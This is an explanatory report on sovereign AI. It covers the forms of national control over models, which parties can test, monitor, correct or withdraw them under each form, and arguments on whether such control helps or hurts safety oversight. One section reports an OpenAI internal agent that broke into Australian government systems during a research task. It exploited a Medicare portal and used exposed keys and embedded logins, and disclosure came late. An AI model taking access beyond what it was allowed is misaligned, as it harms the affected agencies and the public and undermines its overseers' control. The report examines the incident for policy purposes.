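# National control over AI models and its effect on safety oversight

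## What governments ask for and what safety oversight involves

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can use, shape or keep running on its own terms. The term covers anything from a rule that citizens' data must stay on servers inside the country to a language model that a national institute trains from scratch. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, though only a handful have funded dedicated computing capacity to support theirs.

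Most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) come from a few companies in the United States and China. Those companies also do much of the safety oversight, which includes testing a model before release, writing rules for its behaviour, watching for misuse, correcting or withdrawing the model when something goes wrong, and reporting incidents. When a government takes control of a model, it also changes who can do this work. Researchers and officials disagree on whether oversight then gets better or worse, and the answer may depend on the form of control and the task.

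### Competing definitions

Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes "harder" sovereignty, which requires every component of a country's AI to be domestic, from "softer" sovereignty, which allows foreign components as long as the country keeps some strategic control over them. Official definitions include both kinds. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a softer definition in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology" and that complete self-containment is unrealistic for any country (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He was also there to promote American AI exports, and under his definition a country that buys them counts as sovereign.

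South Korea's science ministry applies a much stricter test in its national foundation model project. In January 2026 it disqualified the consortium led by Naver Cloud, a Korean company, according to *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026). Naver had used open-source encoders, which turn images and sound into a form the model can process. The encoders had no licence restrictions, but the ministry required a model trained end to end from newly initialised weights.

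The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) grades sovereignty on five levels, from exclusive control by non-EU parties to complete EU control with no critical foreign dependency. It also has a score in which supply chains count for 20 percent and "data and AI" for 10 percent. The Commission used the framework to award a €180 million cloud contract to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Bidders gain credit if models are trained and hosted under EU control, if the customer or an EU authority can oversee the logs directly, and if they can apply security patches without a foreign vendor. None of the framework's published factors concerns how a model behaves. The AI Act, in turn, protects health, safety and fundamental rights but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty", according to the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's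 proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

Academic definitions are no more uniform. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of strategic competition, defines the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat it as a continuum across four pillars: data (D), computing infrastructure (C), models (M) and norms (N). They write a country's sovereignty as a weighted sum,

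S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

where each pillar runs from 0 to 1 and the weights, which add up to 1, reflect the government's own priorities. Two countries with identical assets can therefore get different scores. Control over models also depends partly on the product of D and C, so a country short of either data or computing power finds it hard to achieve.

The four pillars of AI sovereignty don't clearly include safety. Singh and Sengupta describe the norms pillar in their formal model as embedding local languages, values and cultural priorities. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) cites the same four pillars but lists safety protocols under norms, and defines sovereign AI as including autonomy over "safety controls". A government that holds none of the safety controls can therefore be fully sovereign under the first definition but not the second.

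### Where control can enter

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them by running the model over enormous amounts of text until it predicts that text well. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and ratings, so that it learns to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. To serve the model, someone loads the weights onto machines with specialised chips, which receive users' prompts and return answers. Whoever operates those machines can add standing instructions that users do not see, filter prompts and answers, keep logs, and replace the weights with a new version.

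A state can control one of these points without controlling the others, and it can later lose that control. Singh and Sengupta warn that a model that starts out sovereign may pick up foreign dependencies through updates, training on user feedback and links to outside services.

### Forms of control, from nearest the provider to furthest

With local data storage, the provider (the company or institute that trains the model and offers it to others) keeps customers' prompts and files on servers in the customers' own country. The provider still holds the weights, keeps the logs and decides on updates. OpenAI sells this kind of data residency in Europe and Asia, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of products sold as sovereignty. Stanford's institute has taken funding from four of the five large companies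 in the survey, though the findings are not favorable to them. Singh and Sengupta point out that local storage does not by itself keep a foreign company from accessing or managing the data.

Customers have more control when they hold the logs and encryption keys themselves. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, after which Microsoft cannot read the stored data. The provider still has the model's weights and updates. These keys mainly protect stored data, because the prompt must be readable while the model computes an answer. Confidential computing, which seals data off from a machine's operator during processing, can reduce that exposure. Some customers instead negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers.

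In-country hosting moves the model's weights onto machines inside the customer's borders, but the provider still owns them and issues the updates. Whoever runs the site holds the logs, and the operator varies considerably between offers. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud outright, through German subsidiaries, and staffs it with EU residents. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud on Google's technology. These examples from Meinhardt and colleagues concern cloud services in general, and a model hosted on such a cloud may come with separate terms. OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, offers domestic hosting and local customisation, but partner countries cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems.

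On-premise deployment puts a copy of the model's weights on machines in the facilities of the deployer, which is the government, company or agency that uses the model. The provider of a closed model can encrypt and license that copy, so the deployer may have the weights without being free to alter them. The deployer has the logs. The provider writes updates, and the deployer installs them unless the contract gives the provider a remote link. Chinese firms also sell on-premise systems. Zhipu AI markets Chinese models together with on-premise hardware to foreign governments as "sovereign LLM infrastructure", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Governments that buy these systems still depend on Chinese technology, even though they run them in their own countries.

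An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. The deployer holds the copy of the weights and every log, and has to bring updates in by hand or through a controlled transfer. Buyers are mostly in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and many of the deployments are classified. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

A locally fine-tuned model has no fixed place on this scale, because fine-tuning changes what a model does, not where it runs. If the provider hosts the tuned version of a closed model on its own servers, it keeps the weights, the logs and the updates as before. If the deployer hosts it, the deployer has the new weights and the logs. In either case, an improvement to the original model reaches the tuned version only if someone repeats the fine-tuning on the improved model and tests the result again.

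The original provider of an open-weight model has no control over adapted copies. Anyone can download the weights, alter them and run them, so the deployer holds the weights and logs for its own copy and alone decides when to update it. The original provider can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. "National" models are often built this way. Meinhardt and colleagues found that companies adapting AI to local languages still rely heavily on American open-weight models.

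When a model is trained at home, a domestic provider holds the weights and issues the updates. It also keeps the logs if it serves the model itself. South Korea's project is one example, and the model that India's IT ministry chose Sarvam AI to build is another. Countries that take this approach still depend on foreign technology for their chips, and almost all of them use Nvidia's designs.

### The oversight tasks

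Before a model is released, testers check what it can and will do, such as whether it gives real help with a cyberattack or whether users can talk it out of its refusals. They can do much of this through the interface that customers use, but they need the weights or the provider's help to study the model's internals or how easily further training removes its refusals. Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also test models, but they cannot access a closed model before release unless its provider cooperates.

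Behavioural rules state what a model should refuse and how it should handle contested subjects. A provider may write them into a specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the model to follow it. Deployers can add their own instructions and filters. In misuse monitoring, software or people search prompts and answers for signs that someone is using the model to do harm, which requires access to readable text. Correction can mean new training, a new filter or a return to an earlier version. Withdrawal means shutting off the model for one customer or all of them.

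Incident reporting means telling the provider, a regulator or another government that a model has caused harm or nearly did. Someone has to notice the incident and be legally allowed to report it. Sovereignty rules already address some kinds of reporting to foreign authorities. Under the EU's proposed cloud law, a foreign-controlled provider at the lowest of the four assurance levels would have to guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited vulnerabilities to authorities outside the EU, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. That clause concerns flaws in cloud services, not the behaviour of models, but it shows a government treating a report to a foreign authority as a risk in itself.

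Some writers on sovereignty want the state to take over these tasks. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a state must control, among other things, the timing of upgrades and rollbacks, a model's refusal logic, and the logs. The paper holds that a military can rely extensively on outside models and still keep this control if its own software layer governs routing, constraints, logging and final approval.

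The table shows who is able to perform each task under each form of control, not how well they perform it.

| Form of control | Testing before release | Behavioural rules | Misuse monitoring | Correction and withdrawal | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data storage | Provider in full; deployer through the interface | Provider; deployer within the provider's limits | Provider and deployer | Provider | Provider and deployer |
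| Customer-held logs and keys | Provider in full; deployer through the interface | Provider; deployer within the provider's limits | Deployer; provider only while it processes a request | Provider | Deployer; provider for what it sees live |
| In-country hosting | Provider in full; deployer through the interface | Provider; deployer within the provider's limits | Site operator and deployer | Provider, through the operator if a local partner runs the site | Site operator and deployer |
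| On-premise | Provider before delivery; deployer on its own machines | Provider through training; deployer through instructions and filters | Deployer; provider only over a remote link | Provider writes a fix, deployer installs it; deployer can shut the model off | Deployer; provider only over a remote link |
| Air-gapped | Provider before delivery; deployer on its own machines | Provider through training; deployer through instructions and filters | Deployer alone | Provider writes a fix, deployer carries it in; only the deployer can shut the model off | Deployer alone |
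| Locally fine-tuned version | Provider for the original; fine-tuner or host for the new version | Provider and fine-tuner | Host and deployer | Host; a fix to the original needs fresh fine-tuning | Host and deployer |
| Adapted open-weight model | Original provider for the base model; deployer for the adapted one | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, for its own copy only | Deployer |
| Model trained at home | Domestic provider | Domestic provider | Host and deployer | Domestic provider, except for copies of published weights | Domestic provider and deployer |

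The deployer can stop using the model in every row, so the column on correction and withdrawal shows who can change the model or shut it off. Contracts change some entries. For example, zero data retention removes most of a provider's ability to review past use, even when the model runs on the provider's own machines. The largest change is from in-country hosting to on-premise deployment, where the deployer takes over monitoring and the power to shut the model off, while the knowledge of how the model was made stays with the provider.

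### Why governments want control

The main reason officials give for wanting national control over AI is their dependence on foreign providers. The European Commission says that three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. It fears that foreign laws could compel access to data and that decisions made abroad could cut off a service. American allies also worry about their data, according to the London policy institute Chatham House, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that US companies store overseas. The fear of a cut-off grew after the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, says that governments abroad saw the suspension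 mainly as proof of an American "kill switch".

National security is a separate reason that can lead a government to want a model for one particular job. In September 2026, South Korea picked a consortium of 32 companies and institutions, including the operator of its nuclear plants, to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity. Naver Cloud, whose general-purpose model the same ministry had disqualified in January, leads the consortium, The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

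Language and culture matter most where foreign models serve people badly. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Singapore's SEA-LION are both aimed at Southeast Asian languages and contexts. Chatham House adds that non-democratic governments also have values to protect, and worry about the answers their citizens might get from a foreign model. Governments also want to build up their own industries. Vietnam wants to become a regional centre for AI, Germany wants AI "Made in Germany", and South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025. Sellers have encouraged these ambitions, and sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

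Safety is also a motive, in the sense that governments want leverage over AI companies. Stanford HAI reports that many governments want sovereignty in order to regulate AI systems, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists the wish to hold AI companies accountable through a physical presence in the country. The Stanford FSI memo finds that large cross-border dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological threats or out-of-control AI agents, have not been central to the debate in many middle powers and emerging economies, which see them as remote or less urgent than access to the technology.

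Some argue that national control weakens safety oversight because the provider can no longer see how people use its model, or fix or withdraw it. Others argue that control strengthens oversight because a government that can inspect, test and stop a model doesn't have to rely on a foreign company's assurances. A third group proposes exchanging assured access to frontier models for commitments on safety and security.

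## The case that national control weakens oversight

Some critics oppose sovereign AI for reasons other than safety. *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (2025), from the Center for Data Innovation, accuses Britain of protectionism for giving better market access to AI services hosted on its own soil than to equally secure ones hosted elsewhere. In Lawfare's *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) objects to "strong" sovereignty, by which he means fully domestic AI. He fears that it will set off an arms race and draw money and researchers away from public-interest and open-source projects. He doesn't argue that a central provider monitors misuse better, or that thieves could more easily steal weights held abroad. He wants open-source models to thrive, although no provider can monitor or withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded.

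The safety case therefore draws on people who disagree about many other issues. Its four arguments concern monitoring, expertise, theft and restraint, and each applies to different forms of control.

### One team watching one service

Suppose criminals find a way to get a model to help them break into hospital networks, and they try it through accounts in several countries. If one company serves all those accounts from its own machines, its staff can connect the attempts and change the filter or the model for every customer. If each country runs its own copy, each operator sees only part of the attack, and a fix reaches only the copies whose operators install it.

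The argument rests on three premises: attackers reuse their methods across borders, a team that sees more traffic spots those methods sooner, and a central fix arrives faster than many separate ones. If all three hold, moving a model to separately run sites makes misuse harder to monitor and correct. On this argument, storing data locally does little harm because the provider still runs the model, but on-premise and air-gapped copies lose most of the benefit of central monitoring and fixes.

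The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came close to this position in its 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS wanted to slow the worldwide spread of the most advanced model weights to allow time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards. The rule placed no new limits on foreign customers' use of the models through apps and programming interfaces. This supports central testing and safeguards before weights spread, but BIS did not discuss catching attackers across accounts.

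A model offered through a single service can also be withdrawn quickly. In June 2026, after the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, the company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice and disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Governments that fear being cut off see the episode as a reason for national control.

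The argument assumes that the provider can see the attacks. This premise is the most likely to fail, because zero data retention makes the attacks much harder to see. The argument also assumes that the provider looks for misuse and acts on what it finds, which a customer has to take largely on trust.

### Scarce expertise

Frazier says the shortage of talent may be the most significant obstacle to strong sovereignty. Few countries have enough people to build and manage advanced systems, and he thinks the others will have to let foreign experts help, even where this creates vulnerabilities.

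The safety argument rests on a shortage of specialists who can test models and build their safeguards. If twenty countries each train a model, they divide those specialists among twenty teams, many of which repeat the same work. Each model then gets weaker testing and safeguards than one large developer could provide. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* predicts that economies of scale will keep AI development in the hands of a few actors. Safety work has similar economies, since a safeguard built once protects every user of the model.

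Only around 15 percent of the AI talent in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was educated there, compared with over 50 percent in Singapore and Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States, according to a workforce report cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A largely migrant workforce can leave, and the article warns that the war with Iran will make it harder to keep. But these figures count AI workers of all kinds, so they are weak evidence of how many people can test a model for dangerous abilities.

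This argument applies mainly to models trained domestically and to local adaptations of open-weight models. When a provider hosts its own closed model in another country, its specialists still test it. Even for domestically trained models, the argument depends on each developer having to do all the testing work alone and on the number of specialists staying fixed. Developers can reuse published tests and methods, and a model well behind the frontier needs less testing for the most dangerous abilities. National programmes may also train people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Frazier himself expects governments to invest in domestic education until they depend less on foreigners.

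### More places to steal from

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model outside the provider's filters and monitoring, and can train away its refusals. The provider cannot correct or withdraw the stolen copy.

In its 2025 rule, BIS argued that sending advanced models, or the means to produce them, outside the United States raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It considered the danger greater for weights than for chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

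A simple calculation shows why the number of sites matters. If each site has the same yearly probability *p* of losing its weights, and thefts at different sites are independent, the probability of at least one theft among *n* sites is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each site had a 1 percent risk per year, a made-up figure, ten independent sites would have a combined risk of about 9.6 percent per year. Real sites are neither equally secure nor independent. One badly guarded site can add more risk than nine well-guarded ones, and a flaw in shared software could expose all of them at once.

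The rule would have required a licence to export the closed weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and vetted recipients that met security conditions. It did not cover open-weight models, or closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight one. Anthropic publicly supported the rule, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, days before companies had to comply.

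### What protects weights held abroad

That same month OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments. The first partnership was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI expected 200 megawatts of it to go live in 2026 (*Introducing Stargate UAE*). OpenAI set out how it would protect its models in a short paper, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*.

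The paper refers to "models" rather than weights, but its promises would cover both. OpenAI promises to use hardware security, cryptographic safeguards and a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every request and trusts no user or machine by default. It says that it will strengthen protections as its models become more capable, and that it will invest in defences against physical attacks, insiders, supply-chain tampering and advanced hacking. It also promises that no person or organisation will get access to its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval, and that it will continuously oversee everyone who has access. Because some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations, it says it will assess the risks each time before it deploys a new model.

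The last promise matters most for the theft argument because it gives OpenAI a stated reason to keep its most dangerous models away from a weakly guarded site. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The paper names no outside auditor and no security standard that a site must meet, and OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing its assessments. The paper also doesn't explain what would happen to the weights if a partnership ended or a host government demanded access.

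Governments attached their own conditions to the Gulf data centres, but these were aimed more at chips than at weights. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily stop chips from reaching China. AI hardware is bulky, he said, and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", as The National (2025) reported. His argument is fair for chips but doesn't apply to weights, which a thief can send over a network.

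Just Security noted in 2025 that nobody outside the US-UAE talks knew what physical and cyber security conditions would apply, who could access the data centres remotely, what compliance information the US government would receive or what penalties it could impose. The UAE's ambassador promised a "Regulated Technology Environment" with extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols and regular audits in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. G42, the state-backed Emirati company that would receive many of the chips, built that framework itself and then got it approved under Commerce Department guidelines, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*.

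In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for the requirements to be published. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, praised G42 before Congress for a voluntary plan to track its chips cryptographically and verify who used them, and said it could give American policymakers "total transparency". *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that G42 had at that point announced only its "intent to develop and implement" the plan.

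Washington then relaxed its controls. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since July 10, UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. According to the rule, both are expected to have become American companies by then. Exporters must still confirm that every end user, not only the buyer, is on the approved list, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026). This check limits who gets the chips, but the rule has no provision on model weights, so it doesn't control how well the recipients guard a model.

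Just Security's 2026 article argues that the change frees G42 from the security conditions on earlier shipments and may make weights harder to protect, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some commentary on the change inaccurate and says it will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Public evidence can't settle the matter, because only a first batch of chips, of unstated size, had reached G42 before the rule changed, and most of the assurances come from the company and the two governments. Data centres in the region are also at risk of physical attack. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard has threatened the Stargate site.

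The best reply to the theft argument is that sovereignty isn't the main reason weights go abroad. BIS accepted that American developers may need to store models overseas to serve foreign customers well. Under the 2025 plans for the UAE, G42 was reportedly to receive a fifth of the chips, with the rest going to American companies. A country can also run an open-weight model, which nobody needs to steal because its weights are already public. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) added such models to the country programme.

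This reply narrows the argument to closed frontier models on in-country, on-premise or air-gapped machines, because local data storage needs no new copy of the weights and adapting an open-weight model exposes no secret weights. An air gap makes remote theft harder, but it also leaves the provider unable to notice an insider making a copy. It is uncertain whether a further site adds much risk for these models, since that depends on how well its operator guards it compared with the provider's own data centres.

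### More parties to an agreement

One argument is that restraint becomes less likely as more countries train frontier models. Developers or governments might one day agree not to train or release a model they consider too dangerous, but the agreement would work only if everyone capable of building the model joined and kept to it. Each new national developer adds another party that would have to agree, and a government that has spent heavily on its own developer has reasons to resist a slowdown.

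Frazier comes close to this when he warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which countries seek control because they fear rivalry, then cooperate less and produce the rivalry they feared. He gives the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as an example. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had emphasised shared rules and safety protocols, but French officials used much of the Paris summit to promote the French developer Mistral and attract capital, and President Macron pledged to "simplify" EU regulations. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes the same pressure more widely, with policymakers removing safeguards that might slow their own progress because they fear that China or the United States will dominate AI.

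But that rivalry began without many new national developers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces it to governments' use of investment, subsidies and export controls to favour dominant AI firms. The argument therefore also assumes that new developers will be capable enough to matter, because a pact about frontier AI doesn't need to include the developer of a regional language model such as SEA-LION.

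Keeping the number of developers small may not produce restraint either. Safety organisations have tried to get governments of countries without leading developers to press the United States and China, through domestic law, lobbying and a proposed treaty. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says he thinks this approach is failing and cites the troubled EU AI Act as the main example. After the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models, he wrote in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the rest of the world had become so powerless that Washington could cut it off as a side effect of domestic policy. If he is right, countries without a frontier developer have little to bargain with. A country that had one could offer to hold it back in return for restraint elsewhere.

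That is the strongest reply to the restraint argument, though it assumes that governments would use their new leverage to improve safety. Stanford FSI suggests one reason they might: governments may care more about shared safety once models that can cause serious harm across borders are widely available. But by then the dangerous models would already have spread.

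## The case that national control strengthens oversight

Supporters of national control want public institutions to take over more of the safety decisions that providers now make. They include European and Asian officials, backers of publicly funded open models and scholars of accountability. According to Chatham House, the EU's 2025 AI plan promotes democratic values, and South Korea's lead strategist wants freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US-China technology race. These officials mostly argue for independence, so their position needs further argument to support a claim about safety.

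### Who should set the rules

A model's behavioural rules settle questions that societies disagree on, such as how it should discuss religion or a disputed border. People who live under such rules should be able to challenge them and remove whoever wrote them. Citizens can challenge their own government's rules in court and vote that government out, but they have little power over a foreign company. A government answerable to them therefore has a stronger claim to set the rules.

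Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, ask whose values a sovereign system embeds and "with what degree of democratic legitimacy". They point out that national control may not be enough. In India the central government owns the AI infrastructure, but the states often handle cultural and language questions. People in Tamil Nadu could object to a rulebook written in Delhi for some of the same reasons they would object to one written in San Francisco.

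A government may have the standing to write rules and still write them badly. It can also regulate a model without owning or hosting it, by passing a law that binds foreign providers. The accountability argument therefore applies to behavioural rules and incident reporting under every form of control, including ordinary use of a foreign service. Australia had no such law in 2026 and found that it could demand little.

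### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to research how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It needed no account or password because it had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page.

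Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the security team had documented it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

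The agents had also reached systems at the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. In Victoria, they used a publicly exposed key to download survey totals. At the crime bureau, a model used login details embedded in a public map. OpenAI notified the bureau on 18 September and the health statistics body on 24 September.

The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI says its models took no records about individual patients or crimes. Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials from the Medicare portal, but OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of this.

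OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

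The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. The review also found that the government's own procedures, built for malicious attacks, could not readily identify an incident of this kind. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines.

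In November the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The rules would cover every frontier company that wants to operate there. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

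The breach is good evidence that a government needs legal authority over foreign providers, because OpenAI chose when to tell Australia, whom to tell and how much to say, and it remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The breach gives little support for owning or hosting a model. The agent was part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation work, and Australia would have learned nothing about it from hosting a copy of another OpenAI model in a Canberra data centre.

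### Incident notice across borders

Australia could not have relied on American reporting laws either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

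The Medicare breach probably fell outside both California's and New York's laws. California's SB 53 covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also covers a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If the laws had applied and their deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 27 August in California and 15 August in New York.

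Even when an incident must be reported, the report may not reach the country where the incident happened. Legal summaries of the two laws mention duties to notify state offices but not foreign governments. California may pass a report to its legislature, its governor or the federal government, but doesn't have to. A foreign ministry couldn't get the report through a public records request, because the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's records law.

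A government that wants prompt notice therefore has to write its own rule or negotiate an agreement. Companies may not resist much, since both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Inspecting the weights

Holding a model's weights also helps a government test it. A customer of an online service sees only prompts and answers, and the provider can change the model after the customer has tested it. Some dangerous behaviour may not show up in the answers that testers collect. A government that holds the weights can also examine the model's internal workings and find faults that it would miss through the service.

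Testers who have a model's weights can run checks that other customers cannot. They can keep a fixed copy and confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. They can fine-tune a spare copy to see how easily its refusals can be removed, or whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. They can also record the numbers the model computes internally while it answers, and train a small program to recognise patterns that accompany, for example, false statements. A defence ministry can run tests on secret material without showing the provider the questions.

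A government that has only a model's weights can't tell what data the developer used or which problems the developer found and didn't fix. It also needs the training records, which is one argument for publicly funded open models. According to Chatham House, Switzerland's Apertus is a fully open model designed to be easy to audit. The OpenEuroLLM project also aims for transparency.

The benefit is largest for fully open models and models trained at home, and smaller for open-weight models whose training data is secret. An on-premise copy of a closed model may offer little if the provider has encrypted it or the contract forbids inspection. Storing data locally offers no benefit. Governments also need people who can do the work. Singh and Sengupta say that India lacks a coordinated approach to managing models after release, which limits its ability to govern updates, correct bias and control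 behaviour. A safety institute could also get the same access to a foreign model by agreement, even if the country has no model of its own.

### Avoiding one shared failure

If every ministry and hospital in the world relies on one provider, a bad update or a flaw its testers missed affects all of them at once. Separately built systems are less likely to have the same flaw, and users of a faulty one can switch to another. Several independent systems are therefore safer than one, including when a foreign power switches a model off, the danger Ross Douthat describes in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026).

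How much safety this adds depends on how independent the systems really are. Suppose each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of failing in a given year, and a share *c* of that risk comes from a cause that would bring down all of them together. The probability that all fail in the same year is then roughly

c·p + ((1 − c)·p)^n.

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If three systems each have a hypothetical 10 percent risk of failure and share no causes, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. If half of each system's risk comes from a common cause, that chance rises to about 5 percent, and adding more systems barely lowers it.

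National models share many dependencies, from American base models to Nvidia's chips. A trick that gets past a base model's refusals may also work on the versions adapted from it. The argument is therefore much stronger for models trained separately at home than for local adaptations. A country that replaces a foreign provider with a single national champion still depends on one system.

Having several systems helps when a country can recover from a failure by switching to another model, but it makes things worse when a single failure can do harm everywhere, as when someone steals the weights of a model that can help build a weapon. Each extra site makes at least one such theft more likely.

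### Noticing harm locally

Many of the harms a model causes depend on local law and language, and a model's safeguards are often weaker outside English. If a government chatbot misstates a rule on disability payments, the provider sees a fluent answer and perhaps a satisfied user, while a welfare office receives a run of rejected claims a month later. People complain to the offices, clinics and newspapers they know, so local institutions should notice some harms that a distant provider misses.

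Australia has organised its oversight partly on this basis. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, while the AI Safety Institute monitors, tests and shares information. This arrangement does not require a national model. Control helps most when a local body also holds the logs, which is possible when the customer keeps them, a local operator hosts the model in the country, or the model is deployed on-premise. Investigators can then trace a complaint back to the prompts and answers that caused it.

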